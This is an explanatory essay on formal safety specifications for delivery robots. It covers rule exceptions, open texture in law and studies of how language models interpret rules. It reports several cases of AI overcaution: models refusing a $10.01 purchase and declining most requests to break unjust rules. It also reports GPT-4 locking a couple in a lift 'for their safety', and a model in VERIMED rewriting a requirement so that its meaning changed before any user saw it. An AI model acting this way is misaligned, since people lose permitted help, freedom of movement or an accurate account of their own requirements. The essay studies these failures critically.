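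The list forbids any exception its writers didn't include. If a police officer waves a robot into the road to get it away from a gas leak, the robot has to disobey. If it meets a wheelchair user where scaffolding narrows the pavement, it cannot roll off the kerb to make room. The verifier cannot distinguish an exception the residents rejected from one nobody mentioned, so it treats both as forbidden and would prove that the robot stays beside the gas leak.

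Leaving "Abnormal" undefined avoids having to list the exceptions but can make the rule worthless. If the verifier has to prove the formula for every possible meaning of the predicate, that includes the meaning under which "Abnormal" is never true, and the formula becomes the strict ban again. If one suitable meaning is enough, "Abnormal" can always be true, and a robot that spends all day in the middle of the road satisfies the formula.

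Circumscription does not solve this problem if the engineers apply it to the road rule together with what the robot did. When number 7 drives onto the road for no reason, the rule implies that its situation was abnormal, because a robot in a normal situation would have stayed off the road. The smallest set of abnormalities that fits the facts then includes one for every violation. This inference is sensible for a description such as "birds fly", because a bird that does not fly is unusual. For a demand, the same inference excuses every violation. The engineers can prevent this by deciding what is abnormal from the exception statements alone, without using the road rule. "Abnormal" then means exactly that one of the stated exceptions holds, which amounts to a closed list.

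### "All" in descriptions and demands

The difference between descriptions and demands is also central to *The Dangerous “All” in Specifications* (Berry and Kamsties, 2000). The warning that requirements with "all" or "never" are often untrue applies, they argue, to sentences that describe the world. Their example is "Each person has a unique national insurance number." Some people have more than one number, others have none, and some report an invalid number or somebody else's, by accident or on purpose. An engineer who believes the sentence is less likely to look for such cases, and the software then fails when one turns up. True sentences of this kind, such as "Each human is mortal", are rare.

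A statement that is false as a description can be reasonable as a demand. Berry and Kamsties recommend requiring the system to deal with each input that someone claims is a national insurance number, whether or not it is one. The University of Washington's *Optative vs. indicative moods* gives the example "everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes". This is false as a description as soon as somebody steps on barefoot, but if it expresses a wish, the designer has to decide what should happen then.

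The description "Ambulances always sound their sirens" would be dangerous in the town's world model. The verifier could use it to prove that a robot whose only sensor is a microphone clears the way for every ambulance, but the proof would not cover a crew that drives with the siren off at night.

The distinction is less reassuring for "Robots must stay off the road". A demand cannot be false, but the residents who made this one may not want the robots to obey it in every case. The insurance demand is safe partly because "deal with" leaves the response open, so the system can treat a forged number differently from a valid one. "Stay off the road" prescribes the same response in every situation. Berry and Kamsties advise engineers to treat universal demands as a reason to search for more contingencies that the system must handle. The residents' rule also needs a search for cases in which it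 should not apply.

### When people let a rule give way

Experiments on waiting in line suggest some of what such cases have in common. For *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues recruited 407 people online and kept the answers of the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant judged cases in one setting: a deli, an airport security line or a bathroom. In one of the 25 cases, a customer who has dropped a soup spoon wants another without queuing again. Participants said whether cutting in was acceptable. They also rated, from −50 to 50, how it would affect the person cutting in and various people in the line, and what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

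The share of people who approved varied gradually from case to case, with no clear split between permitted and prohibited. A simple amended rule, such as "you may cut in unless you want the main thing people are queuing for", did not explain the pattern. The rating about everyone doing the same was the most strongly related to the verdicts, while the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable influence. These are correlations, so they do not establish how people reached their verdicts. But the question "what if everyone did that?" suits a fleet of robots unusually well. A person who cuts in line rarely causes everyone else to do so, whereas any exception in the formula applies to all two hundred robots at once.

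In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) combined data on queuing and two other rules into MoralExceptQA, a test for language models. It has 148 short stories, and the study of each rule had between 149 and 403 participants. The stories vary who gains, who loses and whether the action defeats the purpose of the rule.

| Rule | Case | Said it was acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| No cutting in line | A traveller's flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
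| No cutting in line | A diabetic customer urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| No interfering with a neighbour's property | A stranger offers Hank $100 to break all the neighbour's windows | 3% |
| No interfering with a neighbour's property | A stranger will kill Hank's son unless Hank paints over a mural by the neighbour's daughter | 87% |
| No jumping into the pool, because splashes ruin the art beside it | A small girl jumps in without much noise but with a big splash | 32% |
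| No jumping into the pool, because the noise distracts the art class | A bee is attacking a child, who needs to get into the water | 70% |

The swimming rule is useful because Jin and colleagues invented it and told participants its purpose. The residents' road rule also has a purpose, and knowing it could settle many exceptions at once. If a street is closed to traffic for a party, there is no reason to keep robots off it when the rule is meant to prevent crashes, but there still is when the rule is meant to keep the road clear for fire engines.

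Whether people make an exception also depends on how large the violation is. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 Americans ten everyday policies, each with six degrees of violation. When a customer lived 15 miles outside a delivery area, 90.6% refused the order, but when the customer lived a hundredth of a mile outside it, 59.6% accepted. In a case closer to the town's, 83.3% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead. A formula can easily include an exception for emergencies. Tolerance for small violations is harder to include, because letting a robot go a hundredth of a mile past its delivery area just makes the area slightly larger.

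### How language models treat exceptions

In 2022, language models did not share these judgements well enough to fill in the exceptions by themselves. On MoralExceptQA, random answers scored about 49 out of 100 on a measure that combines both kinds of error. OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 54, and reached 64 when Jin and colleagues asked it a series of questions about the rule's purpose, the gains and the losses. Many of the models they tested either nearly always kept to the rule or nearly always broke it.

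DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that later models were much stricter than people. They tested 13, including OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on the same 60 combinations of policy and violation. OpenAI's models refused significantly more often than people in all 60, and Google's in 48. When asked to buy a friend flour for no more than $10, most models would not pay $10.01, although 92.3% of people would. Telling models to reason by an ethical theory made little difference. Training GPT-4o on 50 people's answers and explanations cut its average distance from human refusal rates from 42.6 to 15.9 percentage points, and some of the improvement carried over to policies outside the training data. The test allowed only yes or no answers, so no model could call the friend to check, as a careful assistant might.

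Models can be this strict even when they recognise the exception. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on users' requests for help in breaking rules that were unjust, absurd, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The models declined to help in 75.4% of these cases, although they discussed the reason against the rule in 57.5%. They helped least often, in 22.7% of cases, when the rule was valid but the user had a good reason to break it. A model may refuse to help break a rule for reasons unrelated to its understanding of the rule, so these figures do not measure how well it could list exceptions to the road rule.

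In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), adding context such as good consequences or personal ties moved most models towards breaking a rule. The shift was considerable for "Do not break your promises" and close to zero for "Do not cheat". A model that interprets the residents' sentence afresh each time could therefore be too rigid about one rule and too easily persuaded about another.

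Tests with explicit default rules separate the logic from the moral judgement. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) used made-up words, so that models could not rely on remembered facts, and added information one piece at a time. When a new fact defeated a conclusion that GPT-5.1 had accepted, the model withdrew the conclusion only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but gave the right new answer in only 20.3% of cases. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-32B was 67 percentage points worse at accepting facts that defeated its conclusion than facts that supported it. With step-by-step reasoning, the gap fell to 1 point.

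Newer models do better. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,440 problems with default rules and priorities, and a program checked every answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% overall, but only 57.5% of the problems that required finding where the support for a rejected conclusion failed. It solved 92.9% of last-link problems and 71.8% of weakest-link ones. The paper tested no Claude models and no proprietary OpenAI models, so the best current systems may score higher. But these problems come with rules and priorities, which the residents have not supplied.

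### Ask, propose cases or leave it to a supervisor

The easiest way to look for missing exceptions is to ask people an open question, such as "When may a robot be on the road?" They will probably mention crossings and perhaps ambulances. But people usually leave exceptions out because they do not think of them, and an open question does little to help with that. In the experiments with people, the researchers wrote the cases and the participants only judged them, so the results do not show how many exceptions people can think of unaided.

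They do show that people without training in logic can judge a concrete case. Software could therefore describe the ambulance and the wall, and ask whether the robot may roll into the road. A language model can draft many such cases even if its own verdicts are unreliable, because the residents decide. Their answers may be hard to generalise, since a "yes" to the ambulance may not extend to a fire engine, or to a doctor in a private car. Asking what the rule is for would help the engineers with this. People will also disagree about some cases, as they did about the delivery just outside the area, which 59.6% accepted, and no set of proposed cases will include everything that could happen.

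A strict rule with a human override does not depend on a complete list:

G ∀r (OnRoad(r) → (OnCrossing(r) ∨ Authorised(r)))

Authorised(r) means that, within the past minute, a supervisor has given robot r permission to be on the road. Unlike an undefined "Abnormal", this predicate has a fixed meaning, and the engineers can prevent the robot's own software from switching it on. The override can also cover cases that nobody could have been asked about in advance. The proof does not show that the supervisor will decide well or quickly. If one person supervises two hundred robots, an ambulance may wait a long time for an answer.

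DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that rigid rules may be preferable where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. A robot in traffic endangers drivers who had no part in the decision, which favours strictness, but so does a robot that holds up an ambulance endanger its patient. The most sensible arrangement is probably to list the urgent exceptions that residents approve when they see the cases, and to leave the rest to the supervisor:

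G ∀r (OnRoad(r) → (OnCrossing(r) ∨ (LetsAmbulancePass(r) ∧ ¬VehicleComing(r)) ∨ Authorised(r)))

The engineers can then find further cases in the supervisors' log. If the supervisors keep authorising the same detour around the scaffolding, the engineers can ask the residents about it, add it to the list if the residents agree, and run the proof again.

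## Cases that no rule-writer foresaw

The residents forgot the ambulance when they made their road rule, but anyone who had thought of it could have asked them a clarifying question. Nobody can ask about a thing that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the town also has a by-law from 1958, "No vehicles in the park", and the first delivery robot arrives at the park gate. It has wheels and a motor and carries goods, like a van, but it is small and moves at walking pace, like a pushchair. The councillors of 1958 had no opinion on delivery robots, so the minutes of their meetings won't help.

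The by-law has what philosophers call open texture, which means that new kinds of cases can arise where it is unclear whether a term applies. If safety demands have open texture too, some cases will stay undecided no matter how many good questions the software asks.

### Words with gaps in them

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 paper, "Verifiability", to argue against a crude form of verificationism, the view that a statement's meaning lies in the observations that would prove it true. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) quotes his main example. Someone looks next door, sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The way people have used the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species.

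Shapiro and Roberts define a predicate P as having open texture if there could be an object a for which neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether P(a) is true. They observe that this often happens when something speakers took for granted stops being true. The word "mother" was clear when the same woman normally produced the egg, gave birth and brought up the child, but technology has since made it possible for three different women to do these things.

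"Supervisor" could become ambiguous, as "mother" did. Today one employee watches the robots, can stop them and answers for accidents. If a program watches the robots, a contractor abroad can stop them and the operator's lawyers answer for accidents, then the rule "Every robot must answer to a supervisor" no longer has a clear meaning. The town can then do what English speakers did with "mother": decide the case, let the word have two meanings, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother".

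Vagueness is easier to deal with in advance. The residents already know that "near the playground" is unclear at certain distances, so they can choose a threshold today. Waismann held that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture, because nobody knows where the next doubt will come from. An unstated exception involves no doubt about whether the words apply. The robot that made room for the ambulance was plainly on the road, and the residents could have said at once that they didn't mind.

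Some new cases only look like gaps in meaning. Waismann also imagined a metal that passes every chemical test for gold but emits a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would reply that "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as ordinary gold, so scientists could find out whether the metal qualifies. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* likewise criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. That reply doesn't help much with "vehicle" or "supervisor", since scientists could not discover in a laboratory what a supervisor is. Shapiro and Roberts find open texture intuitively plausible for man-made things such as cars and chairs.

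### The park and the memorial truck

The by-law comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) that a general word needs a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with it. A car is in the core of "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are in what Hart called the penumbra, where it is debatable whether the word applies. Logic cannot settle these cases. If delivery robots are vehicles, the by-law bans them, but somebody has to decide whether to count them as vehicles.

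Hart returned to the park in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and gave two reasons why rule-makers cannot settle everything beforehand. They don't know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring, and so their aims are partly unformed. Whoever banned vehicles chose the peace of the park over the convenience of drivers, but had not weighed that peace against the pleasure of a child in an electric toy car. When such a car turns up, they have to choose, and the choice makes their aim more definite.

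A clarifying question can bring out an intention the resident already had, for example that "pavement" included the kerb. But if the resident first hears of the toy car through the question, they have to form an intention in order to answer, and they might form a different one on another day.

The Harvard legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart was wrong even about the core. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is certainly a vehicle, but it's far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller largely accepted the penumbra but rejected the idea that language alone fixes the core. On Fuller's account, we exclude a noisy car without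 thinking only because it would be unwelcome whether the rule is meant to keep the park quiet or to protect pedestrians.

Fuller's other example is a rule that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man nods off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has broken the rule as written, although it was meant for people like the second.

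The truck example shows engineers the risk of defining "vehicle" by wheels, weight and an engine and then forgetting why the town wanted the rule. But the purpose alone doesn't give them a formula either. A quiet delivery robot may enter the park if the by-law is meant to limit noise, but perhaps not if it is meant to keep the paths clear for prams. If nobody recorded the purpose, or the councillors had several, people end up arguing about the purpose instead of the word "vehicle".

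### Whether people judge by wording or by purpose

Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested the disagreement on volunteers recruited through social media. In one study, 200 people judged cases under four rules, including Hart's and Fuller's. The table shows the estimated share who saw a violation, with examples from a rule against shoes in a flat whose owner wants clean floors.

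| What the act goes against | Example | Saw a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and purpose | Dirty boots | 93% |
| Wording only | Brand-new shoes | 62% |
| Purpose only | Bare feet covered in mud | 22% |
| Neither | Clean bare feet | 4% |

Both mattered, but wording mattered more in every example except the park. The wording-only case there was a toy car, which most respondents apparently didn't consider a vehicle.

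In another study, 272 people considered a restaurant that bans dogs because one had annoyed the customers. Ninety percent said a dog quiet enough to pass for a toy broke the rule, but only 48% said the same of a guide dog. A robot dog is closer to the cases that worried Waismann. Respondents rated it as fairly annoying and as behaving much like a real dog, and 27% said it broke the rule.

The preference for wording depends partly on how researchers ask. In a further study, 364 people rated from 1 to 7 whether someone had broken a rule. When the survey didn't ask about blame, acts that violated only the rule's wording averaged 3.46, about the same as the 3.54 for acts that violated only its purpose. When it also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the averages were 4.58 and 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues suggest that when people can express disapproval separately, they treat "did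 they break the rule?" as a question about the text. Software that asks residents whether a robot "broke the rule" could therefore get different answers depending on what else is on the screen. Asking whether the robot should be allowed to do it partly avoids this problem, because a formula needs to capture what residents want to permit, regardless of what they think the old wording covered.

There are good reasons to stick to a rule's wording. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* reports studies with 5,794 participants, including a game in which two players gained by coordinating without communicating. This incentive made them follow the literal meaning more closely. Residents who disagree about what the park is for can still predict how their neighbours will read "no vehicles".

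*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that in earlier experiments, language models' judgments of such cases correlated very highly with people's. However, a single model's repeated answers vary less than the answers of a comparable group of people, so they would understate how much the residents might disagree about a new case.

### Written principles for AI models

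AI companies already govern their models with principles written in ordinary language, so researchers can count the cases those principles leave undecided. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) opens with GPT-4 running a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown against a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their safety, then later released them because further confinement might do more harm than good.

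For the main experiment, He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude. Five other language models judged whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

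He and colleagues also tried to repair the worst rules. They had one model judge each conversation under twelve strategies from legal interpretation, such as reading the rule narrowly or broadly, and measured disagreement as

D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

where P(y) is the share of the twelve that reach verdict y. With yes-or-no verdicts, D is 0 if all twelve agree, 0.41 if one dissents and 1 if they split evenly. Software then searched for rewordings that lowered the average. "Your response must discourage and oppose torture", along with slavery and other cruelty, became "must not promote or condone" them, and D fell from 0.265 to 0.027.

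Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change in meaning. But a reply that never mentions torture satisfies the new rule and arguably breaks the old one, so the judges may agree more because the new rule requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent verdicts may not be the ones the rule-maker intended.

For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote over 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Three models then judged whether replies from OpenAI's models complied with OpenAI's published specification. The judges agreed only moderately, scoring 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science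 course without evolution or climate change. One judge passed the reply because everything in it was true, and another failed it because omitting established science made it factually unreliable. The specification required accuracy but had no rule on whether omissions violate that requirement.

These figures don't estimate how often principles fail in daily use, because Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to be hard and the judges may have made mistakes. They also aren't direct evidence of open texture, because someone writing the rules could have described each of these situations, and most of the trouble looks like vagueness or conflict between principles. But if detailed documents leave this much undecided in situations that people can already describe, there is little reason to expect them to do better in new ones.

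### The argument that no set of questions is enough

Hart's and Waismann's points combine into an argument against ever completing a safety specification by asking people questions:

1. A specification is complete only if, in every situation the robots could meet, it gives a verdict that the residents would stand behind.
2. A finite set of questions can settle only situations that somebody is able to describe at the time.
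3. The robots could meet situations that nobody is able to describe at the time.
4. In some of those, the earlier answers won't determine a verdict that the residents would stand behind.

It follows that no finite set of questions completes the specification.

Completeness is a very high standard. Engineers accept small probabilities of failure elsewhere, and the town could accept that a few rare cases will go wrong. But it is hard to estimate how many, because past data provide little information about kinds of cases that have never occurred.

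The claim about finite questions is too strong. Answering "no" to the single question "May a robot ever drive into something bigger than a shoebox?" also covers objects that have not been invented yet. A formula based on sizes and speeds classifies every situation that the world model can represent, so it has no visible penumbra of unclear cases. Hart describes rule-makers who freeze the meaning of a word as settling future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". The formula likewise leaves no doubt about whether it applies, but the residents may not want the result when an unforeseen case arises.

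Margalit's *Open Texture* argues that we should expect indescribable situations because we cannot imagine every state of affairs in which we might apply a term. Hart grants that rules could provide for everything if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all their combinations. A fenced warehouse comes closer to that than a street does, but even there, asking about cases one at a time is impractical. Forty yes-or-no features have about 1.1 trillion combinations, and at one question per second the residents would need almost 35,000 years.

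Unforeseen cases are a problem mainly when they change an old answer, and often they don't. Hart points out that a simple rule against killing works well, although killings differ enormously, because very few circumstances change our minds about it. Similarly, "Robots must not run people over" should still hold however many new kinds of scooter are invented. Demands that balance safety against something else are more easily upset by new situations. Hart's example is the duty to take reasonable care. Stopping to look for traffic is usually a small burden, but not when the driver is taking a man to hospital before he bleeds to death. "Robots must not get in the way" is a demand of this sort, and so is much of what "endanger" covers once it includes risk.

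The argument therefore refutes the claim that rules can cover every case on an open street, but it doesn't show that the gaps are large or that they occur where people get killed.

### Ways to limit the damage, and what they cost

The town can keep the robots where surprises are rare. If they run only on mapped streets at set hours, the engineers can model most of what happens there, but people outside the area get no deliveries. The boundary also doesn't stop residents from bringing new gadgets, costumes and pets into the mapped streets, so the model will go out of date.

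A specification can require the robots to stop when they meet something the model doesn't cover. The verifier cannot reason about states that are missing from the world model, so the formula has to mention a warning sign inside it. Let Familiar(r) mean that the readings of robot r's sensors fit the model's predictions:

G ∀r (¬Familiar(r) → F[0,2] Stopped(r))

A proof of this formula shows that the robot stops within two seconds of a strange reading, but not that every new thing produces such a reading. The sensors may register a delivery drone that has landed on the pavement as an ordinary box until it takes off and hits someone in the face. False alarms are also a problem because they stop the robot needlessly, and teenagers will soon learn to trigger them by wearing a particular hat. Stopping may be more dangerous than continuing, for instance on a level crossing, so the town needs a rule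 about where to stop, and that rule can also fail to cover unforeseen cases.

Engineers can also over-approximate a term by replacing it with a broader one that is easy to measure. "Vehicle" might become "anything on wheels that weighs more than 10 kilograms". This covers delivery robots and probably most of their successors, but it also bans the memorial truck and every electric wheelchair. Hart predicted that a rigid definition would force us to include cases that we would have wanted to leave out.

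Broadening a term makes a rule more cautious when the term is in a prohibition, but less cautious when it is in an exception. Suppose robots must stay out of the road except for an ambulance. If engineers broaden "ambulance" to "anything with a flashing light", robots may roll into the road for a gritting lorry. Engineers therefore have to narrow the terms in exceptions, but then a real ambulance with a broken light gets no help.

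Finally, the town can give somebody the authority to revise the rule. Hart notes that legislatures do this when they require "safe systems" of work and leave an expert body to define the phrase for each industry. Rulings on individual cases can also clarify a rule. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's ideas to AI, describes how precedents on a disputed phrase accumulate until people can infer its permissible meanings. After rulings on the robot, the toy car and the truck, it would be easier to decide whether the rule covers the next unusual machine.

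However, the first robot to face a new case acts under the old formula, and somebody may get hurt before the board meets to revise it. Each revision also needs a new proof, and possibly a new variable in the world model.

A language model could rule on new cases in seconds. Some American judges already consult one, according to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026). Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping", and Joshua Deahl asked it whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it. Supporters expect cheaper and more consistent interpretation, while critics doubt that the models are reliable. By Hart's argument, there is also no settled meaning in the penumbra for the model to report, so its answer is a choice between the park's peace and somebody's convenience, and the residents never gave it the authority to make that choice. The town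 could still use the model's answer as a stopgap if it can only make the robots more cautious and lapses unless the board confirms it.

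## Detecting ambiguity by comparing several translations

Competing readings of a sentence are easier to look for than cases nobody could foresee, such as delivery robots in 1958, when the councillors wrote their rule, because the readings are in the sentence from the start. A language model that translates the sentence into a formula once picks one reading, and whoever receives the formula never learns that there was a choice. If the model translates the same sentence several times, it may pick different readings, and the differences between the formulas can reveal the ambiguity.

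Comparing the formulas requires a solver, a program that determines whether any situation makes a given formula true. Comparing their text doesn't work because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing.

### The procedure

1. Give the model a fixed list of variables, so that all its formulas are about the same things.
2. Have it translate the sentence N times, in separate conversations and with enough randomness for its choices to vary.
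3. Test every pair of formulas for agreement with a solver.
4. Put formulas that agree into the same group. If there is more than one group, flag the sentence.
5. For any two groups, keep a distinguishing case.

The test in step 3 takes two formulas, a and b, and a formula C that states background facts. The two agree if both of the following are unsatisfiable, which means that no situation makes them true:

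C ∧ a ∧ ¬b

C ∧ b ∧ ¬a

The upper formula describes a possible situation that a allows and b forbids, and the lower one describes a situation that b allows and a forbids. If the solver finds such a situation, it returns the values of the variables, so the same test also provides a case that distinguishes a from b.

Hall and Eiers illustrate this with the fluid in a dialysis machine. Suppose the demand is "Keep the temperature between 33 and 40 degrees", T is the temperature in Celsius, and C says only that T lies between 0 and 100. Five translations might fall into three groups. (The full formulas begin with G, which makes no difference here.)

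| Formula | T = 33 | T = 36 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: 33 < T < 40 | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| b: 33 ≤ T ≤ 40 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| c: 33 < T ≤ 40 | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The formula C ∧ a ∧ ¬b is unsatisfiable, because b allows every temperature that a allows. C ∧ b ∧ ¬a is satisfiable, and the solver might return T = 33. Comparing a with c gives T = 40. Asking about these two temperatures is enough to tell all three groups apart. Asking about 36 degrees would not help, because every reading allows it.

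The background facts can change the result. If, according to C, the heater cannot take the fluid outside the range from 35 to 39 degrees, all three formulas correctly agree, because no possible situation separates them. But if C is wrong about the heater, the comparison misses a real difference.

### VERIMED and the dialysis machine

Hall and Eiers built this procedure into a system called VERIMED and ran it on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement five times, using a shared list of 85 variables. The solver found more than one group for 12 requirements (19%).

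VERIMED then tries to remove the ambiguity. It gives the language model the distinguishing cases and one formula from each group, and the model rewrites the sentence. The system translates the new sentence five times and repeats the process until all the translations agree. After the rewriting, VERIMED flagged none of the 64 requirements. The user reviews the new wording only after the model has chosen between the readings.

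| Before | After | What the model decided |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature must be within 33 to 40°C | Within 33 to 40°C "inclusive" | Both endpoints are allowed |
| The limit for air in the blood line is 0.2 ml at flows of 0 to 200 ml per minute, and 0.3 ml at 200 to 400 | The lower range includes 200 and the upper one starts above it | The stricter limit applies at exactly 200 |
| After staff confirm that the dialyser is empty, the blood pump "cannot be started anymore" | It "cannot be started or kept running anymore" | A pump that is already running must stop |
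| A pump delivers anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume" | It delivers it "at exactly the set rate" | The set volume no longer counts |

The endpoints hardly matter to a patient, but the anticoagulant might, because the machine's specification now ignores any volume a doctor sets. The new sentence is clear and all five translations of it agree, but it no longer means what the old one did. A reviewer can catch the change by comparing the two versions, but someone who sees only the new one has little reason to suspect that anything is missing.

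The loop ends only when the translations agree, so the drop from 12 to zero mainly shows that the model can find wording that it translates consistently. The drop is not evidence that this wording matches what the machine's designers intended, and Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they do not measure this directly.

The figure of 12 is uncertain too. Five translations can form at most five groups, yet the paper lists 14 groups for the anticoagulant rule and six for each of two others. Perhaps the model split some requirements into several statements, which the program compared separately. That would also help explain why only 44% of the pairs agreed, when 52 unanimous requirements out of 64 should have put the figure above 80%. One rewrite specifies that two consequences "must hold simultaneously", which changes how the model structures the formula more than what the requirement means. If this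 explanation is right, some of the flagged requirements may not have been ambiguous.

### Samples that share a reading

When all the translations agree, the model has a stable reading of the sentence, but the speaker may have meant something else. Suppose a resident of Chicago writes "Keep the temperature between 33 and 40 degrees" about a robot that delivers chilled food. In Fahrenheit, this is just above freezing, the range of a household fridge. If the model assumes Celsius in all five translations, they will agree perfectly, but the robot will keep the food at about the temperature of a warm bath.

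*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows how much agreement is needed to conclude that a model's most common answer is right. It uses L to measure how widely the model's errors are spread, with the most common wrong answer making up at most 1/L of all wrong answers. A wrong answer can therefore make up at most 1/L of all answers, so any answer with a larger share must be right. If errors are spread evenly over two wrong answers, L is 2 and a majority is enough, but if all errors come from a single systematic misreading, L is 1 and even unanimity proves nothing. In cases where the leading answer was wrong, the paper estimated median values of L between 1.33 and 1.50 for different models, which puts the necessary share at 67% to 75% in a typical case. However, L is unknown when translating a new sentence.

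Stable errors are common where the right answer depends on something the model hasn't been told. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) examined 229 questions that a model had first answered wrongly. On 154 of them, ten further samples all gave the same answer, which was wrong in 93 cases. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small test on legal documents, found that two models each repeated the same label on 28 of 30 items. Of those, one model got five persistently wrong and the other got six. Claude Sonnet repeated its label on only 25 items but had one persistent error.

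The most direct evidence about ambiguity comes from Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*. They sampled answers from a small model with 4 billion parameters to 131 ambiguous questions from AMBROSIA, their earlier benchmark of database questions. Neither five nor ten samples covered all the readings of any question. Hall and Eiers used a stronger model and more randomness, so their samples probably varied more. However, they did not test VERIMED on sentences already known to be ambiguous, so it is unknown how many ambiguities it missed among the other 52 requirements.

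More translations help if the model occasionally produces the second reading. If it does so with probability p in each translation, all N translations miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.1, five translations miss it 59% of the time, and it takes 29 translations to bring the risk below 5%. If p is practically zero, as it may be for Fahrenheit in a prompt full of Celsius, no practical number of translations is enough.

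The comparison can also miss a reading that the listed variables cannot express. When Hall and Eiers planted a fault in each of the 64 requirements, one faulty version came out equivalent to the original because the variables could not capture the difference. VERIMED's logic also describes only one moment at a time, so it has to approximate a rule that a pump "stops and remains stopped", and it could not distinguish the silencing and disabling readings of the red button. To tell such readings apart, the software needs a solver for temporal logic, and the distinguishing case becomes a short sequence of events.

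### Asking the model to list the readings

An obvious alternative is to tell the model that the sentence may be ambiguous and ask for every reading. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, using AmbiEnt, a collection of 1,645 sentence pairs. They counted a sentence as ambiguous when its readings differ in what they imply or contradict. For example, "The novel has not been banned in many schools" can mean either that not many schools have banned the book or that there are many schools without a ban. Only the first reading contradicts "The novel has been banned in many schools".

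GPT-4 was given four worked examples and asked to write out the readings and their consequences. On 50 sampled items, people recruited online judged its answers correct 32% of the time. They judged the readings in the data set correct 90% of the time, but linguistics students and the researchers had written those. The 90% therefore shows that ordinary people can recognise good readings, not that they would think of them unaided.

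Later models were not clearly better. *Correct-Detect* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) whether sentences from AmbiEnt were ambiguous, and the models recognised between 0% and 21% of the ambiguous ones. On AMBROSIA, Saparina and Lapata found that GPT-5.4 listed all the readings for 16.0% of the ambiguous questions at high reasoning effort and 8.4% at low effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5%. More reasoning effort alone did not solve the problem, though stronger models have since come out.

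Saparina and Lapata trained a 4-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for finding more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions and for adding no spurious answers to clear ones. Before training, the model's samples had never covered every reading of a question. After training, the model covered every reading for 74.1% of questions, and for 49.1% on a different benchmark. About a quarter of the answers it listed on AMBROSIA were wrong.

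The untrained models often have the necessary ability. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026), models could work out 49% to 66% of the readings they had missed once someone put the question unambiguously. Even when a model answered every unambiguous version correctly, it returned all the readings of the original question only 12% to 28% of the time. So a good list of readings seems to depend less on a cleverer model than on one trained to mention the choices it makes. (ClarifySTL's trained detectors are another route.)

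### Disagreement without ambiguity

The opposite error is a false alarm. If a model misplaces a bracket or a time limit in one translation out of five, the solver will report two groups for a sentence that everybody reads the same way.

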